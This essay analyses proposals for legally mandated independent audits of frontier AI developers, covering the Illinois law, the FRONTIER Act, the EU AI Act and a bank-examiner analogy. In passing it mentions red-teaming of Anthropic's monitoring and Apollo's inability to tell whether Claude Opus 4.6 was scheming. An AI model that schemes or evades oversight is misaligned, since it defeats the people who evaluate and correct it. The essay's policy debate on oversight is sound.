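One objection to legal requirements is that they encourage companies to do only the minimum. METR and Anthropic have tried things that no legislator would have thought to require, such as letting an outsider attack Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. Doing only the minimum is a real danger with the Illinois audit, because the auditor checks the developer against a document that the developer writes. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the objection by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having a verifier judge whether the frameworks are adequate. A legal minimum also doesn't prevent companies from offering more, so Anthropic could still give METR its highest level of access.

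Candour is harder to protect by law. In 2025, Anthropic corrected its own wrong answer to METR about training. If wrong answers carried a fine, lawyers might write all the answers, and employees might say little in interviews. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by punishing lies but not honest mistakes. The FRONTIER Act does this for developers' public reports on their models, and it exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. The voluntary system also has a problem with candour, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees. A worried employee may also find it easier to talk to an auditor who has a legal right to ask questions. Compulsion would probably make the most cooperative companies less frank but get more information from the least cooperative.

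The objection about scarce expertise is the strongest in the short term. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The group's members would prefer not to be audited, but METR and Apollo could not cover every developer even if they did nothing else. Lawmakers have responded mainly by delaying the requirements. Illinois's takes effect in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act's verification duty starts only after Commerce has licensed a verifier with capacity to take a client. A start date also gives evaluators a reason to hire and train people, which voluntary access never reliably did.

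Governments face the same shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require CAISI tests before release but let developers launch anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would miss many deadlines, so the requirement would have little effect. But the institute also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

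Every additional outsider who sees model weights or training methods is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Under voluntary access, a developer can cut off a careless evaluator within the hour. The FRONTIER Act would let developers insist on secure premises and forbid auditors to copy or remove material, which deals with much of the danger. It would also require security rules for verifiers to be reasonable and narrow. That restriction is necessary because developers could otherwise refuse access most easily by citing security. Someone would still need the power to suspend access quickly after a leak, and making the developer justify the suspension to a regulator within days would be safer than letting it decide alone.

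### What bank examiners can and can't show

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks and inspect their records. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison in Global Security Mag to criticize Anthropic, where METR had six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote, pointing out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of established practice.

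Krell is right about the numbers, though a bank has far more branches and customers than Anthropic has training runs. The legal difference seems more important. A bank can't decline an examination or choose a friendlier examiner, and it pays its fees to the regulator, not to a firm it could replace. Examiners can also get orders to enforce their findings, while METR can only publish its own.

Bank supervision has weaknesses that AI law could copy by accident. American bank examiners' findings are confidential, so if AI law copied the system strictly, the public would learn less than it does from METR's reports. Even with access, supervisors may not act quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. AI examiners also don't yet have an agreed way to measure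 whether a model is scheming, whereas bank examiners can count capital and loans using agreed rules.

### Who decides who is competent

Evaluators currently have to convince developers of their technical credibility. If developers were required to grant access, evaluators would still need that credibility, but developers would no longer be the only judges of it. Under the Illinois law, the developer still chooses the auditor, but the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If the developer and the attorney general disagree about a particular auditor, a court may have to decide what counts as demonstrated competence.

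Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would decide which verifiers to license and could consult expert panels. Applicants would submit their methods and staff qualifications and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this approach because specialists would compete on methods while the government set only the licensing criteria. A licence could also help a capable newcomer, since it would not depend on a long relationship with an AI company. SecureBio started in Anthropic's lowest tier partly because it lacked such a relationship with the company.

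However, evaluators may be unable to meet the licensing test. The under secretary must find that every part of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. After testing Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo could not say whether the model was scheming, so it could hardly promise that its methods would settle the question for future models. An official who applied the wording strictly might license nobody, but applying it loosely would give government approval to methods that don't work.

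The bill also defines a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimating those benefits requires knowledge of economics and a view about what society should value, and skill at breaking safeguards doesn't prepare someone for either.

Existing evaluators might also struggle to qualify, METR because of its free computing credits and personal ties, and Apollo because of its fees. The audit rules' ban on financial interests could exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic because of their joint business, although lawyers would argue about whether a partnership counts as one. Very strict rules would leave few eligible people who know how to do the work.

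A licence can encourage honesty if a verifier could lose it when a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Reporting a fault would then protect the verifier's business, whereas today it may make its next invitation less likely. The risk is that verifiers would protect themselves by reporting every conceivable fault, making the important ones harder to notice. Politics is another risk, as the quick removal of CAISI's director showed, because the under secretary answers to the commerce secretary.

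Standards could reduce how much officials have to decide. The trade association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested building on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. AEF-1 already sets common minimum conditions for evaluators' work, but it doesn't define how much deception in a model is too much.

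### Whether the law reaches unreleased models

An annual audit can miss the entire period when a company uses a model only internally. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, and an auditor who came every June would not have seen them until staff had been using them for months. Illinois requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the auditor could later check whether Anthropic had followed its own rules. The auditor would be checking records, though, and probably wouldn't test the models.

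The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses purely internally. After the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission would have had a good argument for asking OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could have disputed the Commission's right to examine the internal research model behind most of the agents.

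The FRONTIER Act is clearer because its verification duties expressly cover internal use. Commerce could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident. A verifier would have had a right to request the research model's records, including those on its training, the safeguards and the earlier incidents that OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed to leave out. But the bill would not require a verifier to test each model before its release or let it delay a launch. Apollo's eight working days with Claude Opus 4.6 would have been legal under it, and evaluators who want a month with the final model would still have to ask for it.
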